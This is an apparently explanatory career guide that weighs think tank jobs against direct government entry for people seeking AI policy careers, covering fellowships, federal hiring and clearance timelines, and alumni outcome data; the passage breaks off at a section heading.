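Several experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular piece of research made a difference, or whether the policy was good. It is hard to know whether the policy was good in either of the cases above. Some of the people Huie interviewed worried that the DFC was choosing easier deals in richer countries, and critics of the chip controls say the controls cost American companies sales and helped Huawei.

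The organization nevertheless cites CSET as an example of research that was ready when the government needed it, pointing to testimony to Congress, press coverage, and Matheny's appointment as a presidential adviser. Moss would classify most of these as outputs. When a think tank reports that it published 75 pages, he wants to know who used them and for what. On Think Tanks' *A few initiatives, not many projects, may be the secret to success* similarly complains that think tanks wrongly assume visibility equals influence. It adds that the Center for Global Development can report its successes more easily than most because it organizes its work around a specific problem and a proposed solution. Think tanks that do broader research may have just as much influence but find it harder to show.

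Political scientists haven't settled whether think tanks influence policy. Donald Abelson's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the best source 80,000 Hours found, summarizes the research as showing that they sometimes appear to and sometimes don't, and that even the apparent successes are uncertain. A study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists had less effect than most people would expect, and that the status quo usually held. Think tank researchers do different work from lobbyists but have to overcome the same inertia. The political insiders 80,000 Hours spoke to were more positive and considered think tanks an important source of ideas.

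Andrew Rich, another political scientist, argued in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) that experts have the most influence early, before politicians have taken sides. He also thought that think tanks had damaged their own credibility as they became more numerous and more ideological. His point about timing fits Huie's conclusion about the DFC, that the think tank mattered most in the years before anyone drafted a bill. But early work is also the hardest to connect to a law that passes seven years later, which makes influence difficult to measure.

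Secrecy makes the influence of outside research even harder to judge. If Moss is right that the most effective work is private, outsiders will miss many successes. They will also miss most failures, since few think tanks write publicly about memos that officials ignored. Public accounts of success often come from people with a reason to claim credit. Even the fullest account of the DFC leaves gaps. Moss remembers winning Corker over by answering his objections, while Huie writes that nobody knows exactly what changed the senator's mind.

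A researcher may therefore spend a whole career at a think tank without being able to name one policy they changed. Some people can accept this, especially if they trust their colleagues' judgment about which projects to pursue. Moss suggests that job applicants ask an interviewer what a particular op-ed was meant to achieve, and notice whether the answer includes anything that happened after it was published.

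### Whether outside work needs people inside

Both successes depended on allies in government. Moss and Leo needed Mazzarella at the NSC and aides in both houses of Congress, and Mazzarella had to argue for the idea in meetings that no think tank could attend uninvited. CSET's researchers became the allies themselves. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny borrowed Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The export controls are therefore better evidence for the stepping-stone view than for the idea that a researcher can stay outside. (Critics have objected to such close ties, as they did over RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI.)

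Moss and Leo's own government service mattered too. It gave them the idea, and Huie credits it with teaching them what was feasible and how to persuade people still in office to support it. Coons's aide said that the think tank's experts brought "real-world executive branch experience to the table." While serving, Moss also learned that much of policymaking is getting different parts of the same government to agree. On his first day at the State Department, his boss told him that "the enemy is right here in the building", and he didn't know what she meant.

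The insiders also needed the outsiders. Moss thinks the proposal would have failed immediately if it had come from OPIC's own management, presumably because it would have looked like an agency asking for more power. Mazzarella had a plan to bring to his job interview because two people had worked on it for six years. Outside work and public service complement each other here, and an extra person is worth more on whichever side is short of people. 80,000 Hours suggests that a think tank job probably offers more scope for advocacy than a civil service career, though less than party politics. This is a guess, and it probably describes senior researchers better than assistants.

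A new analyst can't easily copy what Moss does now. A private memo is useful only if a particular official will read it, and that official has to know and trust the author. But junior staff can contribute to this kind of work without having served in government. As a research assistant, Jared Kalow spent months collecting data from OPIC's website, and his work answered the objection that worried Corker most. He worked for two former officials, though, who knew which question needed an answer and which senator was asking it.

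## The case for going straight into government

Some people accept that outside research can change policy but argue that anyone who wants to govern should take their first job in government. The history of the Development Finance Corporation gives this view some support, because the proposal needed Mazzarella on the NSC staff to move forward under Trump.

### The argument for direct entry

The first argument for going straight into government is that officials have authority. They can issue a rule, refuse an export license or change a line in a bill, while a researcher has to persuade one of them to do it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, ideas matter only if someone in government decides to act on them, and implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of ideas. Implementation includes work such as getting past disputes between agencies and drafting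 language that holds up. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on a bill that would put the federal center for testing AI systems into law. Only the committee's members could vote to advance the bill, and committee staff usually work most closely on the wording.

A new employee has none of this authority personally. But politicians and senior officials rely on people they trust, and 80,000 Hours concludes that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference. That is plausible for an aide who handles technology policy for an active senator, but much less so for someone who answers the senator's mail.

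Supporters of direct entry also think that people learn what is feasible by working where decisions are made. Neil Chilson, a software engineer who became a lawyer and then chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, described newcomers' mistakes in *How to break into AI policy* (2026), an interview in Horizon's newsletter. He said engineers often expect a law to run like code. When he warns people from the AI community that a state attorney general might read their definition of AI differently, they ask why anyone would depart from the meaning everybody knows. He also said that an expert may not know which congressional committee to approach, and can lose credibility by seeming not to take the staff's time seriously.

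A year in a congressional office would teach most people these things. But Chilson attributes the skill to experience, including being worn down in a couple of policy debates, and people can get some of that experience outside government. Moss's example is harder to counter, because he had already worked at a think tank and still learned what officials read only by becoming an official.

If an assistant at a think tank usually has to leave and come back to reach a senior post, someone who starts in government can move to a think tank just once, and at a higher level, as Matheny did. So even someone who hopes to influence policy from outside government might do better to start there.

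This premise may be weaker in AI than in older fields. Toner, Matheny's second successor at CSET, came from a philanthropic funder. Because the field is young, few former officials know the subject, so its think tanks may have to promote people who have never worked in government.

Finally, someone who spends two or three years at a think tank has no authority over policy during that time. 80,000 Hours points out that opportunities to change policy can open and close quickly, and that people inside government can act when one opens. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* also warns against paths with long prerequisites, such as a PhD, especially for people who expect the key decisions within a few years. A supporter of direct entry would count a think tank job as another long prerequisite.

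80,000 Hours accepts most of the premises of the case for going straight into government but rejects the conclusion for many of its readers. It recommends junior think tank jobs as particularly good preparation for Congress or the executive branch, and it generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior post usually takes so long. The disagreement is largely about the level at which someone can enter, since the case for direct entry is strong for a person who can start close to decisions but weak for one who would need ten years to get there.

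Inexperience also does more harm inside government. 80,000 Hours notes that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. That is a reason to make early mistakes elsewhere, although several other people normally review a junior official's drafts before they become policy.

### Jobs in Congress

For someone with no policy experience, Congress is probably the most open part of the federal government. Each member's office hires its own people, and many staffers start as interns or campaign workers. Personal staff handle all of the office's work, from scheduling to several areas of policy at once. Committee staff specialize, write more of the legislation, and have more influence over AI policy. Committee jobs are also harder to get, so people often join the personal staff of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later.

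The choice of committee matters. The Senate Commerce Committee has been especially active on AI in recent years, and the House Science Committee has jurisdiction over the federal standards agency and the Energy Department's laboratories. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and even a past donation can tie an applicant to one party. Some are open to permanent residents, but most executive branch posts require citizenship.

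Preparing for a think tank job differs somewhat from preparing for Congress. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, advises interns that a good letter to a constituent will help a congressional application more than a ten-page research paper. Think tanks want a policy brief or a blog post. A think tank assistant who spends two years on long reports may apply to Congress with the wrong writing sample, although most policy employers like a clear memo.

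State governments are another way in, and 80,000 Hours considers them less competitive and much faster than the federal government. But Congress could pass a law that overrides what the states have done.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Placement fellowships try to solve the problem of level by putting people with technical or other expertise into policy jobs they would struggle to get by applying from outside. The Horizon Fellowship, the best known in AI, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work in Washington for up to two years. Applicants need no policy experience.

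Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprints the call for the 2027 cohort. Fellows apply to one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank), and the process is the same for all three. From January to March they take part-time remote training in how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they approach the offices where they want to work, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most start work in the summer.

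The host office directs the fellow's work and Horizon pays the salary, so an office can take on a specialist it has no budget to hire. Critics dislike this arrangement because of who funds Horizon. Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced people who can start quickly.

| Program and level | Usual experience | Annual pay | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Less than 3 years of full-time work and no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
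| Horizon fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress or think tank |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 or more years, with extensive leadership experience | $190,000 or more | Executive branch, Congress or think tank |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 or more years | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 or more years | $250,000 or more | Executive branch |

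Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The first term lasts six months for junior fellows and twelve for the others, and a second term is possible. The senior level is new for 2027. Pay has risen since the previous cohort, which received the equivalent of $113,000 a year.

Horizon's rule for junior fellows is evidence against direct entry for recent graduates. Horizon exists to bring people into public service, has contacts across the government, and offers its fellows' labor free, yet it sends the least experienced ones only to think tanks. Presumably it expects government offices to want people who need little training. A 22-year-old who wins a place will therefore start at a think tank, while a 30-year-old engineer can go straight to the Commerce Department or a Senate committee.

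The program is also small. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a recruitment notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Rutgers, which also advertised the fellowship, lists eligibility to work in the United States as the requirement, but a fellow who isn't a citizen couldn't work in most federal offices.

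The Rapid Response program is for people who already know the field. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes it as an attempt to fill a shortage of government staff who understand AI, cybersecurity and related subjects. Applicants must be American citizens. Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a security clearance, and it encourages former officials to apply. Someone leaving a classified project at RAND would fit this description, so even the fastest way into government may favor people who have already worked closely with it.

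Horizon also has a part-time program, the Career Accelerator, for people who can't commit to a full-time placement. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the intended applicants include mid-career professionals changing fields and academics who want a policy project alongside their research. The program offers mentoring and up to $100,000 in funding but doesn't provide a job.

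### TechCongress

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for a year. In January 2026, 16 fellows arrived and spent three weeks learning how Congress works before joining their offices (TechCongress, 2026). The early-career program is for people with two to six years of experience, and its fellows brief members, organize hearings and write legislation (TechCongress, *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). The senior program requires at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. Its 2026 stipend is $96,720 a year (TechCongress, *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*), well below what Horizon pays a fellow with three years' experience.

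America's Future (2026), which circulated the 2027 call, says fellows must be American citizens and work in person in Washington. TechCongress also lists an AI Security Fellowship among its programs.

These placements best show what direct entry can offer. TechCongress credits its fellows with supporting a 2023 Senate bill that would have required companies to assess the impact of their AI systems, and with contributing to the National Secure Data Service Act, which became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act. "Supporting" and "contributing" could mean anything from drafting the text to minor logistical help, and TechCongress has a reason to overstate its fellows' role. Even so, the fellows were working on live bills within months of leaving engineering jobs or graduate school, and think tank assistants rarely get that close to legislation.

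### Technical jobs in government AI bodies

People who can test AI systems can also evaluate advanced models for the government. The main American employer for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

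Before the name change, NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" to design evaluations, build the software to run them, track national security threats and prepare briefings. A second notice was for someone to evaluate biological AI models, and a third was for a team that measures how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. All three used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual competitive steps when it has too few qualified candidates. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offered guest researcher arrangements, which could suit an academic who didn't want to leave a university.

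Anyone relying on those notices to start a career would have needed a backup. By September 30, 2026, the center's careers page listed both the Frontier Assessment team, which had placed the first advertisement, and the Partnerships team as "not hiring at this time" (NIST, 2026). The Partnerships team writes guidelines and manages agreements with AI companies, so its jobs are among the closest to policy.

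The center has been an unstable place to work. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Critics in the AP article worry about political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

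CAISSI also has little formal power. It writes voluntary guidance, and companies share their models with it by agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is in a similar position, although AP puts its annual budget at about eight times CAISSI's $10 million. It hires research scientists and engineers, and some policy staff. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, by contrast enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It employs lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists, many of them on fixed-term contracts, and generally requires citizenship of a member state. These offices differ in what they can require others to do, which matters to anyone entering government for its authority.

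Junior technical jobs exist, but they are modest. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Computer Science and AI* advertises part-time work at $20 to $24 an hour on NIST's program for evaluating generative AI. The job is for someone with a bachelor's degree, who would work under an arrangement between NIST and a university.

### Programs that closed and opened in 2025 and 2026

Careers pages are a poor guide to which programs still exist. 80,000 Hours' guide to US government work names the Presidential Management Fellowship, which has now closed, as a way into the White House offices that handle AI. President Carter created the program in 1977 to bring people with advanced degrees into federal management, and for decades it was the obvious choice for graduates who wanted to go straight into an agency.

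President Trump ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) Program on February 19, 2025, in the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025). A month later, the program's *Termination of the PMF Program* (2025) announced that the 2025 class would not go ahead. AP's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reported that agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published the final rule, *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025). Fewer than 650 fellows remained by then, and they had to move into ordinary federal jobs or leave by July 1, 2026, at the latest.

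OPM argued that agencies could recruit people with advanced degrees through other programs. The largest new program for AI specialists is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* describes a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares this with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps, which had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. OPM's director told Fortune (2025) that he wanted the first cohort in place by the end of March 2026, which LawAI called very ambitious.

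The Tech Force is mostly a program for using AI in government rather than for governing AI. The projects KTVZ lists include putting advanced AI into drones and building a savings-account platform at the Internal Revenue Service. An engineer who spends two years on such a project would learn how an agency buys and runs technology, which is useful for writing rules about it later. But the engineer would have no obvious say in AI policy.

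These changes have made direct entry easier for engineers and experienced specialists and harder for other graduates. The Presidential Management Fellowship took people from a wide range of disciplines. The Tech Force recruits technologists, the Rapid Response program looks for experienced people, and Horizon's new level requires at least twelve years of experience. A new graduate in history or public policy who wants a federal job now has to rely more on Congress and ordinary vacancies. Britain still has a general program for such graduates, the Civil Service Fast Stream, which moves them through several departments. Smart Thinking's *Roles in the policy sector* calls it a very common way in, but adds that people with think tank expertise often enter government by other means.

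### Narrow jobs and little time to learn

The usual objection to going into government first is that the first job may teach very little about AI policy. Gordon lists constituent casework and requests for flags flown over the Capitol among the common duties of a congressional staff assistant. 80,000 Hours warns that most entry-level policy jobs won't focus on AI at all, and that government work often involves long hours and high turnover. A junior employee who is constantly answering requests has little time to read about subjects such as chip manufacturing. If the former State Department official was right that people in government rely on what they knew when they arrived, a 23-year-old would have little knowledge to rely on.

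Part of this reply applies equally to think tanks, where an assistant may spend much of the week booking travel. A staff assistant in a busy congressional office at least sees how a bill moves and who has to agree to it, and reading about chips at night may be easier than learning how Congress works from a book. The reply applies most to large agencies, where a junior official may handle one form in one program for years, and least to fellowships that assign people to policy work from the start.

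Congressional staff who reach policy roles can also study while they work. Georgetown McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* is open to staffers of both parties who develop policy, draft legislation or oversee programs. A staff assistant who mainly handles constituent requests probably wouldn't qualify.

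## How quickly they hire, compared with government and alignment nonprofits

Supporters of think tank jobs often say that think tanks hire much faster than government. This can refer to either time to hire or time to entry. Time to hire runs from the job posting or the application to the offer or the first day. Time to entry runs from the day someone decides to enter the field to their first day in a relevant job, including time spent on failed applications. Employers usually talk about time to hire, but time to entry matters more to most applicants.

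### Why a short process can take longer

Suppose one group of employers decides in six weeks and accepts 2% of applicants, while another takes six months and accepts 20%. On average, an applicant would need 50 applications to get an offer from the first group and five from the second. Applying for one job at a time, that would take about 300 weeks with the first group and 130 weeks with the second.

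Most people apply for several jobs at once, which narrows the gap. An applicant who sends ten applications every six weeks will have sent 40 in about six months, with a 55% chance of at least one offer by then. Someone who sends five applications to employers that take six months to hire has a 67% chance over the same period.

This arithmetic assumes that every application has the same, independent chance of success, which is too simple. A strong candidate may have a one in five chance with an employer that accepts 2% overall, and for that person the six-week process is faster. A candidate who fails 20 times may be failing for the same reason each time, so 50 applications may not be enough, and there may not be 50 suitable openings.

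GovAI's fellowships seem to be harder to get than any job in this example. If its 100 or so places and nearly 20,000 applications are from the same year, about one application in 200 succeeds. Each person's odds are probably a little better, because some people apply to more than one track. With no degree requirement, the program presumably also attracts many applicants who have little chance. Even so, a place is too unlikely to plan a year around.

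### What the postings offer

GovAI aims to decide quickly for one job, its Entrepreneur-in-Residence post. The post pays people a salary for a year while they set up an organization or project, and it comes with $150,000 in seed funding. According to its openings page, GovAI aims to reply to promising candidates within two weeks and to decide within six weeks of a first conversation. It considers candidates as they apply but warns that it can't reply to everyone.

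Researchers get no such promise. According to GovAI's *Research Fellow*, candidates submit a written application, take an abstract reasoning test and complete one or two paid work tests, then have two interviews and reference checks. Those who reach the work test must also write a detailed plan for their first two years. Candidates can ask for an answer by a particular date, which is worth doing if they already have another offer.

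| Post | Deadline | Length | Pay | Degree required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Research Fellow | August 16, 2026 | 2 years, renewable | $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington; £84,000 to £103,500 in London | None |
| GovAI's *Research Scholar* | August 16, 2026 | 1 year, not renewable | $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington; £75,000 to £95,000 in London | None |
| GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* | Summer 2026 | 3 months | $21,000 in total | None |
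| RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate* | August 10, 2025 | 1 year, renewable for up to 2 more | $47,100 to $156,500 | Bachelor's |

The deadlines for the first two posts come from *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* and Fundit's *GovAI Research Scholar*. RAND's wide pay range covers four grades, and the lowest pays at most $68,100. RAND and CSET both ask for a bachelor's degree. GovAI has no formal degree requirement for research fellows, but it expects substantial research experience, so a recent graduate would rarely qualify.

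Applicants also have to be ready at the right time of year. GovAI planned to open Research Scholar applications at the end of July 2026 and closed them on August 16. The two research jobs share one application, so a person who decided to enter the field in September had missed both.

The fellowships take longer. After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)* lists a deadline of July 12, 2026, for a London program that starts 190 days later, on January 18, 2027. For the Washington version, GovAI scheduled work tests for August, interviews for September and decisions for October.

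The Horizon Fellowship takes longer still. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing shows a deadline of August 28, 2025, for jobs that start in the summer of 2026. If the calendar stays the same, someone who decides in September 2026 to apply will have to wait until August 2027 to apply and until the summer of 2028 to start work.

Short contracts lengthen the time it takes to settle in the field. A GovAI winter fellow finishes on April 9, 2027, and needs another job by then. RAND says its one-year term is meant to create urgency, but the associate will also have to think about renewal within months of arriving. These posts can still be worth taking, since a supervisor and a finished project should make the next job search easier.

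### Competition, and bringing your own money

People with long experience of Washington think tanks say that jobs there are hard to get. In 2021, some of them knew recent graduates of top schools who had spent months applying for entry-level jobs without success. One junior employee recalled being rejected by CSIS at least five times before even getting an interview. An advertised job can attract hundreds of applicants, and internships are also very competitive.

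This is testimony, not a measured acceptance rate, and AI policy has grown a lot since 2021. But there is little reason to think entry has become easy, because more people also want to work in the field. The largest think tanks may advertise two or three dozen jobs at once, most of them in junior research or outside research. Jobs devoted entirely to AI were very rare in 2021, and the usual advice was to apply widely, including for related work such as research funding or government procurement.

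Applicants who bring their own funding can often avoid competing with hundreds of others for an advertised post. Most program directors have more ideas than staff and can't afford to hire, but if a foundation pays the salary, they can take someone on without advertising. Programs generally want such a person for six to twelve months, because training takes up much of the first two or three. The grant may also have to cover part of the think tank's overhead.

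But getting the money also takes time. Established fellowships have their own deadlines and competition, as Horizon's calendar shows. An individual grant can be quicker, but the applicant has to persuade a funder and usually needs an introduction to a program that wants the help. Self-funding is therefore fastest for people who already have some standing in the field. It helps less with internships, which are often limited more by desk space and managers' time than by money.

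### How long federal hiring takes

The federal government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* counts from the day a manager confirms the need to hire, before the agency advertises the job, so the figure isn't directly comparable to a six-week promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 from the request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day.

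The average federal hire therefore waits less than 101 days between the application deadline and the first day, little more than half as long as a GovAI fellow in London. This comparison is slightly unfair to GovAI, which picks its fellows early so that a whole group can start together. But GovAI still takes two or three months to decide, while the average agency goes from the manager's request to an accepted offer in less than two months.

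The federal average covers jobs of every kind across 24 agencies, and few of those jobs are in AI policy. It also includes only people the agencies hired and leaves out the months that rejected applicants spent waiting to hear, so nobody can calculate time to entry from it.

The average federal hiring time barely changed in the years before 2025. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* puts it at 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, a day longer than the year before and four days longer than in 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, is perhaps the closest thing to a think tank inside government. Its inspector general's office found that GAO took about 103 days in fiscal 2024 to fill jobs in critical occupations such as contracting and information technology.

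The Trump administration wants to bring the average federal hiring time below 80 days. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) proposes simplifying background checks and letting agencies share lists of qualified candidates, so that a person who narrowly misses one job can get another without starting again. In August 2026, ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* still described 80 days as a goal.

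### The 2025 hiring freeze and what followed

On January 20, 2025, President Trump barred agencies from filling vacant civilian jobs or creating new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) notes exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. In February, Trump ordered a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four people who left. Later memoranda extended the freeze to July 15 and then to October 15.

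The average time to hire was of little use to most applicants during those months, because the jobs they wanted weren't open. MeriTalk reported that by late November, about 68,000 people had joined the government that year and roughly 317,000 had left. The freeze gave think tanks an advantage over most civilian agencies and a smaller one over national security offices, which could still hire. It gave them none over Congress, because the president's order applied only to the executive branch.

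Although the freeze has ended, agencies now have to meet new hiring requirements. An October 15 order requires every agency to set up a committee that must approve each vacancy before it is filled. Agencies also have to write annual staffing plans. Under the hiring plan that OPM issued in May 2025, job notices for all but the lowest grades must include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders. Agencies must also test candidates' skills instead of ranking them by their self-ratings. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers expect agencies to have trouble carrying out the plan.

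Agencies have since begun hiring again. The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again* reports that federal job announcements rose 23% in March 2026 from the month before. The president's 2027 budget proposal would add staff at the Commerce and Defense Departments, both of which do important AI work, and make deep cuts elsewhere. Newhouse's (2026) *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* reports that in August, OPM set a goal for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers.

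Government agencies don't always hire as quickly as they plan to. The Daily Record's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026) describes an extreme case at the Internal Revenue Service, which by the end of 2025 had hired only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it wanted for the tax season. The Tech Force, the administration's program for technologists, also missed its target of a first cohort by the end of March. WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026) gives May as the first hire's start date.

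The cuts may also have put young people off. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that the transportation secretary and OPM's director went to Texas Christian University in November 2026 to urge students to consider federal careers. If fewer people apply while agencies look for more young staff, those who do should have better odds. An early-career applicant might then get into government sooner even if the hiring process gets no faster.

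### Waiting for a clearance

A security clearance can add months of waiting, especially for people at defense contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days. The government spent 20 of those days starting the case, 97 investigating and 126 deciding. A Secret clearance took 197 days, and the decision again took longer than the investigation.

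The figures were lower at the start of fiscal 2026, when contractors waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). Those averages left out the slowest 10% of cases. The government now includes every case, so the change in method may explain much of the increase.

Figures for the whole government are lower again. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* shows 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, also excluding the slowest 10%. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) notes that these averages include very many military recruits. A researcher joining a contractor should expect a wait closer to the contractor figures.

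About 80% of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, so adding 243 days to the federal government's 101 would overstate the wait for most of them. The 80% figure is rough, since only about half of agencies had responded in the previous quarter, and it covers many jobs that need no clearance. An analyst who will handle Top Secret material every day may well have to wait for the final decision.

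| Process | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Entrepreneur-in-Residence | First conversation | Decision | Up to 6 weeks (target) |
| Average federal job, fiscal 2024 | Manager confirms the need | First day | 101 days |
| GovAI London fellowship, winter 2027 | Application deadline | First day | 190 days |
| Secret clearance for a contractor, 2026 | Case begins | Decision | 197 days |
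| Top Secret clearance for a contractor, 2026 | Case begins | Decision | 243 days |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 cohort | Application deadline | First day | 9 months or more |

A think tank can avoid the clearance wait by starting people on unclassified work. RAND preferred candidates who were eligible for a clearance but did not require eligibility, so an associate could begin on public data about AI chips and apply for a clearance later if a project needed it. People who already hold a clearance have less reason to choose a think tank for speed. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone it has already vetted when they move within the department.

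### Alignment nonprofits

No official body collects hiring times for alignment nonprofits as OPM does for agencies, so this comparison rests on how they hire. GovAI is a partial guide, because 80,000 Hours lists it with research nonprofits rather than think tanks. It hires researchers through written applications, work tests and interviews, and an alignment nonprofit can do the same. Neither has to follow federal hiring rules or get a committee to approve every vacancy, as agencies must under the president's order. Both can therefore hire quickly when they have money and a manager who wants somebody.

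There is little reason to expect think tanks to hire faster than alignment nonprofits. Which one hires a person sooner depends mostly on that person's skills. A machine learning engineer who has published experiments may get an offer from an alignment nonprofit while still learning to write policy memos. A specialist in Chinese industrial policy might apply to alignment nonprofits for years without success, but interest a think tank with one good writing sample.

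### Who gets in faster through a think tank

Think tanks and university policy centers are clearly faster than government for noncitizens, who can't take most federal jobs. GovAI accepts applications from anywhere and can sponsor British visas. But it sponsors American visas only in exceptional cases, and fellows in Washington must already have the right to work in the United States. A researcher in India may therefore be hired much faster in London than in Washington.

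This route is also likely to be faster for experienced specialists with published work, especially if they bring funding or if the office they want to join isn't hiring. Someone waiting for a team at the federal AI testing center to resume hiring could have studied the same models at RAND in the meantime.

Other people may do better by applying to government first. An agency with direct-hire authority can skip some of the usual steps when hiring an engineer. Someone with a current security clearance may be useful to a defense office almost immediately. Congressional offices can take on a former intern or campaign worker within days if they have a vacancy.

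A think tank probably isn't a quick way in for a recent graduate with no specialty and no funding. Junior research jobs attract large numbers of applicants, and CSET wants two years' experience. Such a graduate would do better to apply to think tanks, congressional offices and agencies at the same time than one after another.

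## Where people go afterwards

A think tank job is a useful stepping stone only if a fair share of those who take one go on to government posts. Nobody seems to have published a full record of where AI policy researchers at think tanks go next. The nearest substitutes are figures on fellowships and the public biographies of former staff.

### Christopher Clay's data on nine fellowships

Christopher Clay manually reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles to find out what happens to fellows in AI safety and governance after their programs. He chose nine programs that he thought could lead directly to a job. Three are especially relevant to think tanks and policy work: GovAI's fellowship, the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Talos Network, a European program focused on job placement. They account for 192 profiles, or 30% of the total. The largest group, with 218, comes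 from MATS, which mainly trains technical alignment researchers, so the overall figures describe AI safety in general better than policy work.

Clay's preliminary estimate is that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. If so, fewer than about 40% of alumni work on AI safety elsewhere, including in government, companies and universities. He gives no separate figure for government, and no separate destinations for GovAI, IAPS or Talos.

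The 80% figure is uncertain. Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. He calls the result directional. The profiles include people who were still doing a fellowship, some of whom may count as working in the field only for that reason.

The sample is also incomplete, because Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni, about twice as many as he found. Someone who has left AI has less reason to keep an AI fellowship on a profile, and a well-known researcher may remove it to avoid messages from strangers. If Clay found half of all alumni, the true share still in the field could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other half are doing.

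His count of people who did more than one fellowship is firmer, since it takes less judgment.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20.3%) | 15 | 12 |
| Talos Network | 62 | 20 (32.3%) | 11 | 12 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 4 | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 | 72 |

The before and after columns add up to more than 139 because 13 people did both. The IAPS percentage is based on only four fellows who did another fellowship. Clay also counted direct moves between programs and found nine between GovAI and IAPS. That seems too many for four people, so the count may include some moves twice or draw on other profiles.

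IAPS's own fellows show a similar overlap. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* has biographies of 27 people, and at least six mention another AI fellowship or training program. Three of the six had been fellows at GovAI or were there that summer.

Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% of people went on to another fellowship. Others replied that some people need six months to change fields instead of three. The data can't show how many wanted more training and how many couldn't find a job. Moving from one temporary post to another could add months to an applicant's wait for a permanent one.

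### What GovAI and IAPS report about their alumni

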